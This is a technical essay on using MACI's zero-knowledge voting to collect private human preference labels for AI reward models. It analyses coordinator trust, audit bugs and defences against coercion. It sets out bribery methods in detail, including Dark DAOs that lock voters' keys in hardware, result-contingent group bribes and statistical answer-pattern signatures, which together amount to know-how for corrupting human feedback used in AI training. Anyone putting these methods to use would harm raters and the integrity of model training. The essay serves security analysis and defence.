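Reverse order is inconvenient for anyone who votes on many things. The voter's software has to number a batch of votes backwards, so that the last one posted is number 1. Changing one vote later means sending the whole batch again, so a rater who had put 50 preference labels into one poll would need to send 50 new messages to correct one misclick.

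*MACI v3 Design propoasl*, a draft from the development team, recommended returning to the original order and removing key changes, which it said had "no real value". It argued that a serious briber would buy the whole key instead of a single vote. The team does not appear to have followed this advice, since the version 3 documentation still describes reverse order and later descriptions of the protocol include key changes.

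### What a dishonest coordinator can do

The coordinator can read every vote, including while the poll is open. The zk-SNARK limits what a dishonest coordinator can do with this power. MACI's list of guarantees separates those that depend on the coordinator from those that do not. The table below adds the publication of a result to that list.

| Guarantee | Meaning | If the coordinator is dishonest |
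|---|---|---|
| Correct count | Nobody can publish a false total | Holds |
| No censorship | Nobody can leave out a valid vote | Holds |
| No forgery | Only someone with a voter's private key can vote for them | Holds |
| No deletion | Nobody can alter or delete a posted vote, though the voter can override it | Holds |
| Privacy | Nobody else can read a person's vote | Fails |
| Receipt-freeness | Voters cannot prove how they voted | Fails, because the coordinator can confirm it |
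| Collusion resistance | A briber cannot be sure that a vote is valid | Fails |
| A published result | The poll ends with a count | Fails |

To prevent censorship, the smart contract in version 3 combines each new message with a fingerprint of all the earlier ones. The coordinator's proof has to account for the same chain of messages, so it fails if the coordinator leaves one out. The proof also has to use the private key that matches the coordinator's public key. This stops the coordinator from decrypting a vote with the wrong key and dismissing the result as nonsense.

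Only the coordinator can finish the count, because the proof requires that private key. A coordinator can therefore halt a poll by never publishing the result, as the Privacy Stewards of Ethereum (PSE), the Ethereum Foundation team that develops MACI, acknowledge in *Minimal Anti Collusion Infrastructure (MACI)* (2024). Accidentally losing the key would also halt the poll. Buterin was too optimistic when he wrote in 2019 that a malicious operator could break only collusion resistance.

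A coordinator can also calculate the result privately before deciding whether to publish it. An AI company that coordinated polls of its own raters could therefore withhold any result it disliked. The raters would notice that the company had not published a result, but they would not know what the result was.

### Version 3 and its cryptography

Version 3 adds a step to the 2019 procedure. Voters sign up once with the main contract and then join each poll separately, using a zero-knowledge proof that they hold the private key for a registered public key. Each poll can have its own entry requirements and its own rule for how much voting power each person gets.

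According to Aleksandar's *Anonymous Poll Joining*, the developers wanted a separate joining step because the coordinator in the original version could follow a bribed voter's key changes and find the vote that counted. Joining with a proof should hide the link between a voter's sign-up key and poll key. But PSE's *State of Private Voting 2026*, published in November 2025, warns that MACI still links votes to sign-up keys, which leaves a minor risk that someone could connect the two.

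Using one sign-up for many polls also makes keys more valuable to their owners. According to MACI's 2025 roadmap, most real votes had used a new copy of the main contract, and voters had to sign up with new keys. Each key worked for only one vote, so a voter who sold it gave up little. Under version 3, a person who sells their sign-up key can lose access to later polls as well.

Voters sign messages with EdDSA, a standard type of digital signature, on an elliptic curve called Baby Jubjub. For each message, the voter's software creates a temporary key and combines it with the coordinator's public key to produce a shared secret, which it uses to encrypt the message. A large quantum computer could break both the signatures and the encryption. Since the encrypted votes stay on a public blockchain, someone who built one decades from now might be able to read them.

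MACI uses quadratic voting by default. Each voter receives a budget of "voice credits", and the number of credits needed to support an option is the square of the number of votes. One vote takes 1 credit and five votes take 25, so people can express a strong preference but use up their credits quickly by doing so. Other settings use one credit per vote, or require voters to put all their credits on a single option. The single-option setting, new in version 3, is the closest to a preference label, because the rater picks A or B.

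Posting votes costs money. PSE says a batch of 89 messages costs about 2.8 million gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. That is roughly 31,000 gas per message, one and a half times as much as a simple payment. PSE calls this prohibitive on Ethereum itself but relatively cheap on the secondary networks built on top of it. The developers have also built a relay service that stores the messages elsewhere and posts only their fingerprints to the blockchain.

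### Bugs that broke the guarantees

A zk-SNARK proves only that the coordinator's secret data satisfies a set of equations, called the circuit. If an equation is missing, a false result can have a valid proof. Zokyo's *MACI 1.0* describes a circuit that should have forced the coordinator to count each voter's newest valid vote and ignore invalid ones. A gap in it could have let a dishonest coordinator censor votes, which the proof was meant to prevent. The developers fixed the gap in version 1.2.0.

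PSE Audit (2024) found three critical bugs in MACI in February 2024, two in the circuits and one in the smart contracts. The developers fixed all three, but had to hold a new "trusted setup ceremony" before the fixes could take effect. In the ceremony, several people contribute secret random numbers to create the keys that the proofs need. If they all kept their numbers and colluded, they could forge proofs. MACI's guarantee of a correct count therefore depends on both the circuit and the honesty of at least one participant in the ceremony.

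Another bug stopped a count altogether. During a funding round at ETHDam, an Ethereum event, a MACI team member posted a deliberately invalid vote to test whether the contract was accepting messages. According to MACI's account of the incident, the message included the public key (1, 1), which is not a point on the Baby Jubjub curve. The circuit had to divide by 1 − y to process a key, and because y was 1, it would have had to divide by zero, so the coordinator could not produce a proof. MACI is designed so that nobody can remove a message, so the team had to copy every sign-up and every other message to new contracts and count them there. Voters could check that the team had left out only the faulty message. Version 1.2.1 rejects public keys that are not on the curve.

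The most recent audit is also the most relevant to raters. Liao and Kumar (2026), in *Code Review and Security Assessment For MACI V3*, report 18 findings, including a critical bug that let one person vote many times. It affected polls that used Semaphore to check who could take part. A person's nullifier should stay the same throughout a poll, but MACI's code included the voter's Ethereum address in the calculation:

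Nullifier = H(address ‖ group number, secret)

Anyone can create more addresses for free, so a voter with three addresses could produce three different nullifiers from one secret and vote three times. Removing the address from the nullifier formula solved this problem.

Liao and Kumar also found that a signature check tested the wrong value, which might have let a malicious user submit votes in someone else's name. The developers resolved all 18 findings by March 2026. Regular audits are a good sign, but the software still had serious bugs seven years after Buterin's proposal. A developer who wants to use MACI for preference labels should not assume that a particular version of the software prevents false counts just because the design does.

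### Small polls and few current users

Most real uses of MACI have been small. Its first main user was clr.fund, which lets the Ethereum community decide how to divide money among public projects. When version 1.0 came out, clr.fund had completed seven rounds. The seventh received just over $6,000 in contributions, and the eighth had already passed $20,000. These rounds showed that the software could run a real vote, but they are much weaker evidence that it can resist bribery, because few people would organise a serious bribery campaign for a share of $20,000.

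By 2025 the developers saw less interest in private voting for public projects and turned to decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote on how to run them and spend their money. They built a plugin for Aragon, a popular toolkit for DAOs, and invited organisations to try it. PSE's November 2025 report listed no deployment of MACI on either a main or a test network, even though it rated the software's maturity as high. (PSE was assessing its own product.)

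Dora Factory runs public polls on aMACI, a variant of MACI, including *Should voters be required to show valid photo ID before voting?* in 2026. MACI remains free, open-source software, and its ethereum.org listing, *About MACI*, was current as of September 2026. Its developers were still working on it earlier that year, as the audit fixes show.

PSE's 2024 overview lists "feedback systems where money or power is involved" among MACI's possible uses. It doesn't mention AI or explain how such a system would work, but the description fits paid raters well.

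### Fake credentials and revoting

Cryptographers were working on ways to prevent voter coercion long before MACI. In 2005 Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson proposed giving each voter a real credential and a way to make fake ones that look the same. A voter under pressure hands over a fake and uses the real credential in private. The counting process later removes any ballot cast with a fake, without revealing which ballots those were.

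*VOTEAGAIN* (Lueks, Querejeta-Azurmendi and Troncoso, 2020) describes several drawbacks of fake credentials. Voters have to store the real credential safely and lie convincingly about the fake one. The system can't confirm that they used the right credential, because a coercer could see the confirmation too. *Revisiting Practical and Usable Coercion-Resistant Remote E-Voting* (Estaji, Haines and colleagues) examines earlier attempts to make this approach more practical, including one that stores credentials on a smart card.

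Voters also need to register out of the coercer's sight. *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) proposes in-person registration at a supervised office, where a kiosk in a private booth issues both real and fake credentials. This could work for a national election but would be difficult for a labelling platform with raters in dozens of countries.

Revoting requires less deception. The voter does whatever the coercer demands and votes again later, and only the last ballot counts. Estonia has used this method for years. It is difficult to remove the earlier ballots without revealing who voted twice. *Improved Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections through Deniable Re-Voting* (Achenbach, Kempka and colleagues, 2015) presents a scheme that compares every pair of encrypted ballots. Lueks and colleagues calculate that this would take a single processor core 1.8 years for the 176,574 voters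 in an Iowa Democratic caucus.

VoteAgain, the paper's own system, would need less than 14 minutes. A polling authority checks each voter's identity and supplies encrypted voter and ballot numbers to accompany the encrypted vote. A server shuffles the ballots, decrypts these numbers but not the votes, groups the ballots by voter and keeps the latest in each group. A coercer could try to detect a later vote by making Alice cast exactly 1,009 ballots and then looking for a group of that size. If she had voted again, her group would contain 1,010.

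VoteAgain hides the real group sizes by adding dummy ballots. Suppose two voters cast four ballots between them. If each cast two, the server adds dummy groups of one and three. If one voter cast three and the other cast one, it adds two dummy groups of two. Either way, observers see groups of one, two, two and three.

Haines, Müller and Querejeta-Azurmendi (2023) later found that VoteAgain was no more secure than a simple system with a completely trusted election authority, and proposed a variant that requires less trust. Querejeta-Azurmendi had also helped design VoteAgain.

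Buterin's 2019 protocol resembles the fake-credential approach, because Alice's old key becomes a kind of fake once she replaces it. MACI processes messages in reverse order, which makes it more like a revoting system, where only the last vote counts.

| | Fake credentials | VoteAgain | MACI version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a coerced voter does | Uses a fake credential | Obeys, then votes again | Obeys, then votes again |
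| When the coercer must be absent | During registration and at some point during voting | After the coercion, before the poll closes | After the coercion, before the poll closes |
| Who can read individual votes | Enough trustees working together | Enough trustees working together, according to its designers | The coordinator alone |
| Work needed to filter n ballots | Proportional to n² | Proportional to n log n | One pass through the messages, plus the proof |

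MACI avoids the slow comparisons and the dummy ballots by letting one party see everything. Lueks and colleagues point out that an older type of revoting system also relied on a trusted party to filter ballots in private, but outsiders could not check that party's work. MACI adds a public proof that the filtering and the count are correct. However, because one party sees everything, voters lose the protection of having several trustees share the power to decrypt.

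MACI also drops an assumption that makes revoting safe. VoteAgain assumes that voters have a form of identification that a coercer can neither take away nor copy, and suggests an electronic identity card as an example. A MACI private key is a number, so it can be copied. If a team leader at a labelling firm makes Alice give him a copy of her key, he can wait until she has voted again and then post another vote after hers.

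## How votes can still be bought under MACI

A team leader could still control votes under MACI by copying a rater's key. Someone could also corrupt the coordinator, lock voters' keys in hardware, or pay for a result instead of for individual votes. People do buy votes where they can check them. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell et al., 2025) puts the vote-buying market around Curve, a crypto trading protocol, at more than $250 million. It also reports that one vote-buying service, LobbyFi, controls 8–14% of the votes on major proposals at Arbitrum, a blockchain network. MACI makes votes much harder to check, so a buyer needs another way to check them or a scheme that works without checking.

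### A coordinator who helps the briber

The coordinator can decrypt every message, so a briber with the coordinator's help can find out whether Alice's vote for A was the one that counted. Two posts on Ethereum's research forum propose ways to limit what the coordinator knows.

In *Adding anonymization to MACI*, a voter deactivates her key and stores a hash of a secret number. She later proves that she knows the secret behind one of the stored hashes, without revealing which one, and the coordinator activates a new key for her. If other voters do the same around the same time, the coordinator cannot tell which new key belongs to which voter.

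Alice would normally need the list of stored hashes to make this proof. But the list would also show her whether her deactivation had worked, and voters who know which of their keys are active can sell them more convincingly. In the post's design, Alice and the coordinator therefore make the proof together through multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result without revealing their secrets to one another. Only the coordinator receives the finished proof.

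*Anonymization in MACI* avoids the joint computation. The coordinator publishes a list of deactivated keys, each with an encrypted note of whether the request was valid. Alice re-encrypts her note so that the coordinator can still read it but cannot match it to an entry on the list, and she proves that it came from the list. But the coordinator's proofs take longer, because tracking used keys takes more work as their number grows.

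Both designs could protect a rater who wants to hide an opinion from an employer, but both posts accept that neither design stops a corrupt coordinator from helping a briber. Alice can tell the briber which new key is hers, and the coordinator can confirm how she voted with it.

Dividing the coordinator's power among several people would make this harder. *Collusion-Resistant Impartial Selection Protocol (CRISP)* proposes a committee that creates a shared public key without any member holding the whole private key. Voters encrypt their votes with the public key. Fully homomorphic encryption lets anyone add up the votes without decrypting them, and the committee decrypts only the total. If decryption takes three of five members, a briber has to corrupt three people to read Alice's ballot.

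Committee members also put down deposits, which they lose if someone proves that they misused their keys. With deposits of $10,000 each, three corrupt members would risk $30,000 in total. But if they decrypted Alice's ballot in private, there might be no evidence against them. PSE lists a possible remedy as future work, "secret sharing with snitching", which would make this kind of collusion provable.

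CRISP also has to stop Alice from using her own encryption as a receipt. According to PSE, it stores each voter's encrypted vote in a separate slot and lets anyone add an encrypted zero to that vote. Adding a zero changes the encrypted data but not the vote itself, and outsiders cannot distinguish this change from a new vote. Alice can still prove what was in the ballot she posted, but the briber cannot tell whether she has since replaced it. The protection depends on enough people adding zeros.

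CRISP is more complicated than MACI, and PSE rated its maturity as low. Aragon and Interfold, the project that now develops CRISP, have since released a version on a test network.

### Keys locked in hardware

MACI assumes that Alice can always sign another message. A trusted execution environment can take this ability away. This is a sealed part of a processor that runs a program without letting anyone, even the machine's owner, see or alter the program's data. If such a program creates Alice's key and never reveals it, she can cast only the votes that the program is written to sign.

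*Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* listed this as an unsolved problem in 2019. In *DAO Decentralization* (2023), Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues built a working vote-buying system of this kind, called a Dark DAO. Outsiders cannot tell its members from other voters. Members get paid only if the briber gets their vote, and they keep full use of their keys for everything else.

1. A voter asks a program on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain that runs inside trusted execution environments, to create a wallet. The program keeps the private key and signs ordinary messages whenever the voter asks.
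2. A briber deposits money and lists the voting messages that he wants to control.
3. The voter accepts the offer. The program checks that it has not already signed any of those messages for the voter, then pays the bribe. From then on, it refuses to sign them at the voter's request.
4. The briber tells the program which vote to sign.

The four transactions that a voter needs cost about a third of a cent in total at October 2023 prices.

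Austgen and colleagues built their prototype to work on Snapshot, a platform where DAO members vote by signing messages. The same method should work against MACI. The program would create a rater's key before sign-up, sign a vote for A and refuse to sign anything else in that poll. Only the program could sign a key change or a later vote, so the briber would not have to worry that the rater had secretly made one. *Liquefaction* (2024) notes that the established definitions of coercion resistance do not cover locked keys, and concludes that Dark DAOs "effectively break all of them".

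This works only if the key was inside the program from the start. Otherwise, Alice could keep a copy and override the program's vote with a later message.

The best time to detect a locked key is therefore at registration. Kelkar and colleagues proposed that applicants prove "complete knowledge", meaning that someone outside the hardware has seen, or could have seen, the whole private key. A program can't guarantee to a briber how a key will be used if someone else may also have it.

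In 2019, Buterin described an in-person test of whether a voter knows her own private key. Alice splits the key into two numbers that add up to it, publishes a matching public value for each, and brings the numbers to a meeting in separate envelopes. The verifier checks that the public values add up to her public key, then opens one envelope and checks the number inside against its public value. The other envelope stays closed, so the verifier never learns the key. If a sealed program had given Alice only one of the two numbers, the verifier would catch her half the time. Her chance of passing ten rounds, each with new numbers, would be about 1 in 1,000.

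Such meetings would be impractical for a platform with raters in many countries. Austgen and colleagues thought that secure chips in phones might soon produce these proofs cheaply. The platform would then have to trust the phones' manufacturers, and raters would need phones that have such chips.

In 2023 Austgen and colleagues did not consider Dark DAOs a current threat, because a few large holders dominated most DAOs and a briber could deal with them directly. But in a pool of raters with one vote each, a briber would need to make hundreds of small deals, which a Dark DAO can automate. A Dark DAO also hides how many people have joined, so even a small one could cast doubt on a poll's result.

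### Quadratic voting can lower the price

Austgen and colleagues also found that quadratic voting can make bribery cheaper. In the form they studied, a voter's weight is the square root of the number of tokens they hold. Suppose one person holds 100 tokens, 100 others hold one each, and each of these small holders would sell their vote for $1. Under ordinary token voting, $40 buys 40 of 200 votes, or 20%. Under quadratic voting, the large holder's weight falls to 10 and the total to 110, so the same $40 buys 36%.

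This happens only if the small holders don't raise their prices. Those who care about the result may ask for more once their votes carry more weight, which would cancel the briber's advantage, but those who barely care will probably ask for the same amount.

A large token holder can also use a Dark DAO to get around square-root vote weighting. In one example, a holder with 256 tokens, and so a weight of 16, keeps four tokens and lends four to each of 63 bribed voters. The Dark DAO's program makes these voters vote as instructed and then return the tokens. Each of the 64 accounts has a weight of 2, which gives the holder a total weight of 128, eight times the original.

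MACI usually gives voters a budget of credits instead of counting their tokens, but it has a similar weakness. A single rater needs 100 credits to cast ten votes for one option, but ten raters can cast one vote each using 10 credits in total. A briber would therefore get more votes by buying one credit from each of many raters than by buying one rater's whole budget. Many raters might sell one credit cheaply because they would keep most of their budget for the options they care about.

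### Votes at the start and end of a poll

The order of messages can also reveal whether a vote was final. A commenter on Buterin's post noticed that, under the original rules, nobody could have changed keys before the first message. The first voter could vote for A and immediately switch to a key that nobody holds, which would prove the vote was final. The next voter could do the same immediately after, and so on.

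An unexplained message from someone else would interrupt this sequence, because it could be a secret key change by one of the later sellers. But one such message could cancel only one seller's vote. If two people sell their votes after it, at least one of the votes is genuine, so the briber can offer each seller half the full price. With ten sellers, at least nine votes are genuine, so the briber can offer each seller 90% of it.

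Besides automatic key changes at the start, Buterin suggested having the coordinator collect key changes privately and post them before anyone else could send a message.

MACI now processes the last message first, so this weakness has moved to the end of the poll. Nobody can override a valid vote in the last message. A vote just before it is worth almost as much to a briber, because the briber can count the unexplained messages that follow and lower the price accordingly.

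One fix would be to post many dummy messages just before the deadline, from addresses that outsiders cannot tell apart from voters' own. By PSE's figures, 1,000 of them would use about 31 million gas, and the coordinator's proof would have to cover them all. Reserving the final messages for the coordinator would be cheaper, but voters would then have to trust the coordinator to pass on their late changes.

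### Paying everyone if one side wins

A briber can avoid checking individual votes by making the bribe depend on the overall result. *MACI and group bribe attacks* describes a smart contract that pays the same sum to every registered key if the briber's side wins. Voters don't have to trust the briber, because the briber funds the contract in advance and it pays automatically based on the result recorded on the blockchain.

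Suppose Alice would give up v dollars to have B win instead of A, and the contract promises her b dollars if A wins. Let p be the probability that her vote decides the result. In every other case, she gets the same result and the same payment however she votes. Her expected gain from voting for A instead of B is therefore

p × b − p × v = p(b − v)

This is positive whenever b is greater than v, whatever the value of p. A voter who cares only about money and the result should vote for A, even though nobody will ever see the vote.

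To win, the briber has to set b above the v of more than half the voters. If A wins, the contract pays everyone, including people who voted for B, so the briber pays n × b for n voters. If A loses, the briber pays nothing. For example, if just over half of 1,000 raters value a win for B at less than $2, the briber can win by offering everyone $2, for a total of $2,000.

Open voting would be far cheaper to corrupt. The briber could pay each person for visibly voting for A, whatever the result. Alice would compare a certain payment with her expected loss, p × v, where p is the small chance that her vote changes the result and v is the value she places on the result she wants. The post assumes that p is about 1/n. With 1,000 voters and v = $2, a bribe of just over a fifth of a cent would be enough, and bribing everyone would cost about $2. Secrecy therefore multiplies the briber's cost by roughly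 n.

These figures are better for comparing the two systems than for predicting real prices. If the contract offered Alice $3 and she valued a win for B at $2, her expected gain from voting for A would be only a tenth of a cent. Even a slight preference for answering honestly would outweigh that. The collective bribe is more dangerous when voters hardly care about a decision that is worth a lot to someone else. Raters may not mind which of two supplements a chatbot recommends, but the manufacturers certainly would. (A briber could also pay for a change in the released model instead of a poll result.)

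The post suggests adding fake voters to make the bribe more expensive. For every real key, the organiser would register several others whose votes count for nothing, and would prove in zero knowledge that the right number of keys have zero weight. A briber who could not tell the real keys from the fake ones would have to pay them all. With four fake keys for each real one, the $2,000 bribe would cost $10,000, and the organiser could collect the $8,000 promised to the fake voters.

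Fake keys prevent bribery only if the briber cannot identify the real voters in some other way. Raters could show a payslip or a screenshot of their work account, and the briber could then make the offer only to them. The organiser also knows which keys are fake and could sell that information.

Publishing less detail about the result would help against other kinds of bribe. Breckenridge and colleagues study votes that carry different weights, where an exact total can reveal individual choices. If Alice is the only voter with a weight of 1.2 and everyone else has a weight of 1, she voted for the side whose total ends in .2. Breckenridge and colleagues add random noise to the published totals and correct them if the noise would change the winner. Among proposals where at least five voters would have to switch to change the result, the noise made bribery about 4.1 times as expensive on average.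 It doesn't prevent payment for the result, because the contract can pay based only on who won.

### Coercion in the last minute

Any system that counts a person's last vote is vulnerable to a coercer who stays until the poll closes. Loki, a voting protocol that Giustolisi and colleagues published in 2024, was meant to solve this. Each voter's record mixes her own ballots with dummy ballots from a voting server. To cast a valid vote, she has to list the earlier ballots she cast freely. If a coercer is watching, she gives a false list, and the server ignores the new ballot. She can therefore vote in private before or after the coercion, and she has no password to store.

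Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026), in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*, found that a coercer can often guess the list because most people vote only once. If Alice's record has two ballots and she has voted at most once, the coercer can try all three possible lists: neither ballot, the first or the second.

Qiao and colleagues estimated the danger using figures from Estonia's 2021 local election, in which about 95% of online voters voted only once. Loki allows one ballot per voter in each short time step, so the coercer's chances depend on how many steps remain.

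| Time steps left when the coercer starts | Minimum chance of controlling the vote |
|---|---|
| 3 or more | 80.53% |
| 2 | 53.69% |
| 1 | 26.84% |

After a correct guess, the server's list no longer matches Alice's, so she may be unable to vote again even if the coercer leaves. A coercer who orders her to abstain can sometimes also check whether she obeyed. If her record contains only one ballot at the end, that ballot must be a dummy, which means she didn't vote.

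They also proved, more generally, that a system that counts the last valid ballot cannot prevent last-minute coercion unless voters and the authorities have agreed on secrets in advance. The proof assumes conditions that they believe all known coercion-resistant designs meet. If a voter has no such secret, the coercer can do whatever she can. The coercer can then vote after her if a later ballot easily replaces an earlier one, or before her if it doesn't, in which case she cannot undo the coercer's vote.

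A coercer with Alice's private key could lock her out under MACI's 2019 rules, and under the current rules he can send the last message. She can't fool him with a fake key, because he can check the key she gives him against her public key, which is on the registry.

The repaired version, CR-Loki, gives each voter a random secret number at registration and publishes only an encrypted copy. A voter under pressure can give the coercer a made-up number, and the coercer cannot tell that it is false. The server ignores ballots with the wrong number. It also posts a dummy ballot for everyone who doesn't vote in a given time step. With 1,000 raters and 24 steps, this would produce 24,000 ballots and require 48,000 re-encryptions.

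CR-Loki therefore needs an honest server and a registration process that no coercer can watch. Registration might be hard to keep private at a labelling firm where team leaders recruit raters and set up their accounts. Fake keys, which have been proposed as a defence against collective bribes, might help in MACI because a rater could hand one over instead of a real key. Each rater would need an unpredictable number of fake keys, or the team leader would know how many keys to demand.

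### Groups that do not need proof

Like any secret ballot, MACI does little to stop people who already trust one another from colluding. For example, five friends could agree to prefer answers that praise their favourite football club.

An organiser could look for groups that always vote together. Austgen and colleagues propose a measure called voting-bloc entropy, which treats people with the same interests as a single voter. In its simplest form, it is −log₂ of the largest bloc's share of the vote. If 100 raters all have different interests, the entropy is log₂ 100, or about 6.6. If 30 of them always want the same outcome, it falls to about 1.7.

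Nobody can measure people's interests directly, so an organiser would have to estimate them from past votes, which MACI hides from everyone except the coordinator. Giving researchers access to those votes would weaken the privacy that protects raters from bribers. Even with access, the researchers could not tell from the votes alone whether 30 people had made a pact or honestly agreed.

In MACI, "collusion resistance" means that voters cannot give an outsider convincing evidence of which of their votes counted, beyond what the published result reveals. This holds only if the coordinator is honest, voters control their own keys and can privately send another message before the poll closes, and there are enough other messages to hide it. A briber then cannot enforce a deal for an individual vote, but people can still coordinate their votes or accept payment that depends on the result.

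PSE's comparison of voting systems also lists "coercion resistance" as a property of MACI, but uses the term to mean only receipt-freeness. The term therefore does not imply protection against a team leader who votes with a copy of a rater's key.

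## Putting preference labels through a private tally

*Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* leaves the counting rule open, so MACI could turn preference labels into a vote count for each pair of answers, or even a trained reward model. An AI developer could also act as coordinator and keep the decrypted labels. The choice among these designs determines who can read a rater's labels and how much of the training process the proof covers. Bribery may still work under any of them, because a briber can sometimes infer how someone voted from a correct count.

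### Publishing only the counts

In the design closest to an ordinary MACI poll, an independent coordinator publishes one result per comparison, such as 17 votes for answer A and 8 for answer B. The developer trains the reward model on these counts and never sees an individual label.

A standard reward model loses nothing this way. If k of m raters choose A, the training loss for that comparison is

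−k × log P(A preferred to B) − (m − k) × log P(B preferred to A)

This equals the sum of the m losses the developer would have calculated from the individual labels. With a 17–8 split, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the logarithm of 17/8, or about 0.75, regardless of which people made up the 17.

The volume of messages is much larger than in any poll MACI has handled. Ten thousand comparisons, each labeled by 25 raters, produce 250,000 messages. At PSE's figure for the cost per message, posting them on Ethereum would cost about as much as 375,000 simple payments.

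### Training the reward model inside the proof

Instead of counting the labels, the coordinator could train the reward model on them and output the finished model with a proof that it came from the valid labels. Outsiders would see no counts, and a developer could not leave out labels it disliked.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because it runs for a long time, often involves random choices, and carries its state from one step to the next. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) add that existing methods prove every step, so the work grows in proportion to the number of steps.

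*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares published proving times. Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image-recognition network with 10.1 million parameters. The smallest of the Skywork reward models has 0.6 billion parameters, about 60 times as many, and the largest has 8 billion. The paper concludes that proving every training step of a large language model is impractical with current techniques.

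Their comparison leaves out a more encouraging result from *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which measured proofs of real training steps for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The training used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. Proving one step on a single text took 122 seconds for the smallest model and 249 seconds for the largest, on one A100 graphics processor (GPU). The cryptographic commitments, which fix the hidden numbers that the proof refers to, took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking a proof took less than four seconds.

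These figures allow a rough estimate for a reward model. Each comparison has two answers, so the 3-billion-parameter model would need about 2 × (122 + 156) = 556 seconds per comparison. One pass through 10,000 comparisons would take 64 days on one GPU, or about a day on 64 of them, because proofs of different steps can run in parallel once training has finished. One pass through Skywork's 26 million pairs would take about 458 GPU-years. A small reward model trained only on human labels is therefore within reach, but one trained on tens of millions of machine-labelled pairs is not, except at enormous expense. (The estimate assumes texts of similar length to those in the experiment. Someone would also have to replace zkLoRA's training objective with the Bradley-Terry loss and connect the proof to MACI's.)

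Another option, which takes less computation, is to test the finished model. In zkLLMPoT, the developer first commits to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. An auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model does on them. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds per 512-token text. They added up benchmarks of separate operations, so a complete audit may take longer.

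For preference labels, the auditor could hold back 200 comparisons on which raters had voted and reveal them only after the developer had committed to a reward model. Proving the model's scores for both answers in every comparison would take roughly five and a half hours. A developer who had ignored the votes altogether would probably fail this test, but one who had ignored them on a single topic might pass, because a topic that makes up 1% of the comparisons would appear only about twice among the 200.

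### The developer as coordinator

Training inside the proof also requires the coordinator to have the labels, the model and many GPUs, and the AI developer is the party most likely to have all three. A developer that holds the coordinator's key can also decrypt the labels and use them as it does now, without producing a proof of training.

Raters would have at least as much privacy from the developer as they have today, and they could gain some from the people between them and the developer. A team leader at a labelling firm would no longer need to see anyone's labels, and a rater who labelled under his orders could replace her label later. A corrupt employee of the developer could still confirm a rater's label to a briber.

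An ordinary private database could offer much the same protection if it let raters secretly replace their labels. MACI mainly adds a public proof that the developer counted every valid label and invented none. That proof is very important in a public poll but less so in a labelling contract, where the developer never promised to use every label and may have good reason to discard careless ones.

| Design | Who can read a rater's labels | What becomes public | What the proof covers |
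|---|---|---|---|
| Published counts | An independent coordinator | A count for each comparison | The counts |
| Training inside the proof | Whoever runs the training | The reward model, or only a commitment to it | The counts and the training |
| Developer as coordinator | The developer | Whatever the developer publishes | The counts |

### Small panels reveal votes

A count hides individual votes only if enough people voted, and many preference datasets have too few raters per example. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public ones either use a single annotator per example or combine several annotations into one label. When Alice is the only rater, the count is the same as her vote, so she can tell the briber which comparison she labelled and he can read her answer from the published result, however many times she changed her key.

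Larger panels reveal every vote when they are unanimous. If m raters each pick A with probability p, independently of one another, the probability of a unanimous result is

p^m + (1 − p)^m

With p = 0.75 and five raters, about 24% of comparisons reveal how everyone voted. With 25 raters, this falls to about 0.08%, but labelling costs five times as much.

Easy comparisons are worse, because if 98% of people would pick A, a panel of 25 is unanimous 60% of the time. A coercer can order Alice to pick the obviously bad answer, and if the result is 25–0 against it, he knows she disobeyed. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) describes the same danger in elections, where a coercer tells people to vote for a candidate who would otherwise get no votes. That candidate won't win, but the coercer has taken votes from his preferred candidate's main opponent.

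If four of the five accounts on a panel are a briber's fakes, he can subtract their votes from the total to learn the fifth. This is another reason the count's privacy depends on the identity checks at registration.

None of this contradicts MACI's guarantee that voters have no receipt. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) points out that the usual definitions of receipt-freeness concern whether the voting protocol creates new opportunities for coercion. They don't cover what people can learn from the result itself, for example when the count is unanimous.

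### A pattern of answers can serve as a signature

Raters answer many questions, and a briber can exploit this even when no panel is unanimous. Elections with ranked ballots have a similar problem, called the Italian attack after a practice once common in Sicily. Ten candidates can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, so a coercer can tell each voter to put the coercer's candidate first and the others in an order that probably nobody else will choose. If officials publish the ballots, the coercer can check for each order and punish the voters whose order is missing. *Shuffle-Sum* (Benaloh, Moran and colleagues, 2009) presents a verifiable count for ranked ballots that prevents this check.

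Counting every comparison separately should help because it splits up the ballot. At least one election scheme asks voters for separate pairwise choices instead of a ranking for this reason. But someone who answers hundreds of comparisons in small panels still leaves a detectable trace in the counts.

Suppose the briber flips a coin for each of N comparisons and tells Alice to pick A for heads and B for tails. After the poll, he subtracts the votes for the other answer from the votes for the dictated answer on each comparison, then adds up the N differences.

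1. If Alice obeyed, she contributed +1 to every margin, or N in total.
2. The other m − 1 raters on each comparison knew nothing about the coin. If the comparison was close to even, their combined contribution averages zero and has a variance of m − 1.
3. Over N comparisons, the other raters' votes therefore produce random variation with a standard deviation of √(N(m − 1)).

If Alice obeys, the total shifts by N / √(N(m − 1)) = √(N/(m − 1)) standard deviations. With 500 comparisons and 25 raters on each, this is √(500/24), or about 4.6. If the briber pays whenever the total exceeds 250, he will pay an obedient rater about 99% of the time and a rater who ignored the pattern about 1%. A rater who labels 200 pairs a day would finish the 500 comparisons in two and a half days.

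The calculation assumes that the published counts are exact, that the briber knows which comparisons Alice answered, and that the other raters vote independently and are nearly evenly split. On lopsided comparisons, he would first have to estimate the count without her vote, perhaps with a public reward model, and subtract that from the published count. He could monitor many raters at once by giving each a different random pattern.

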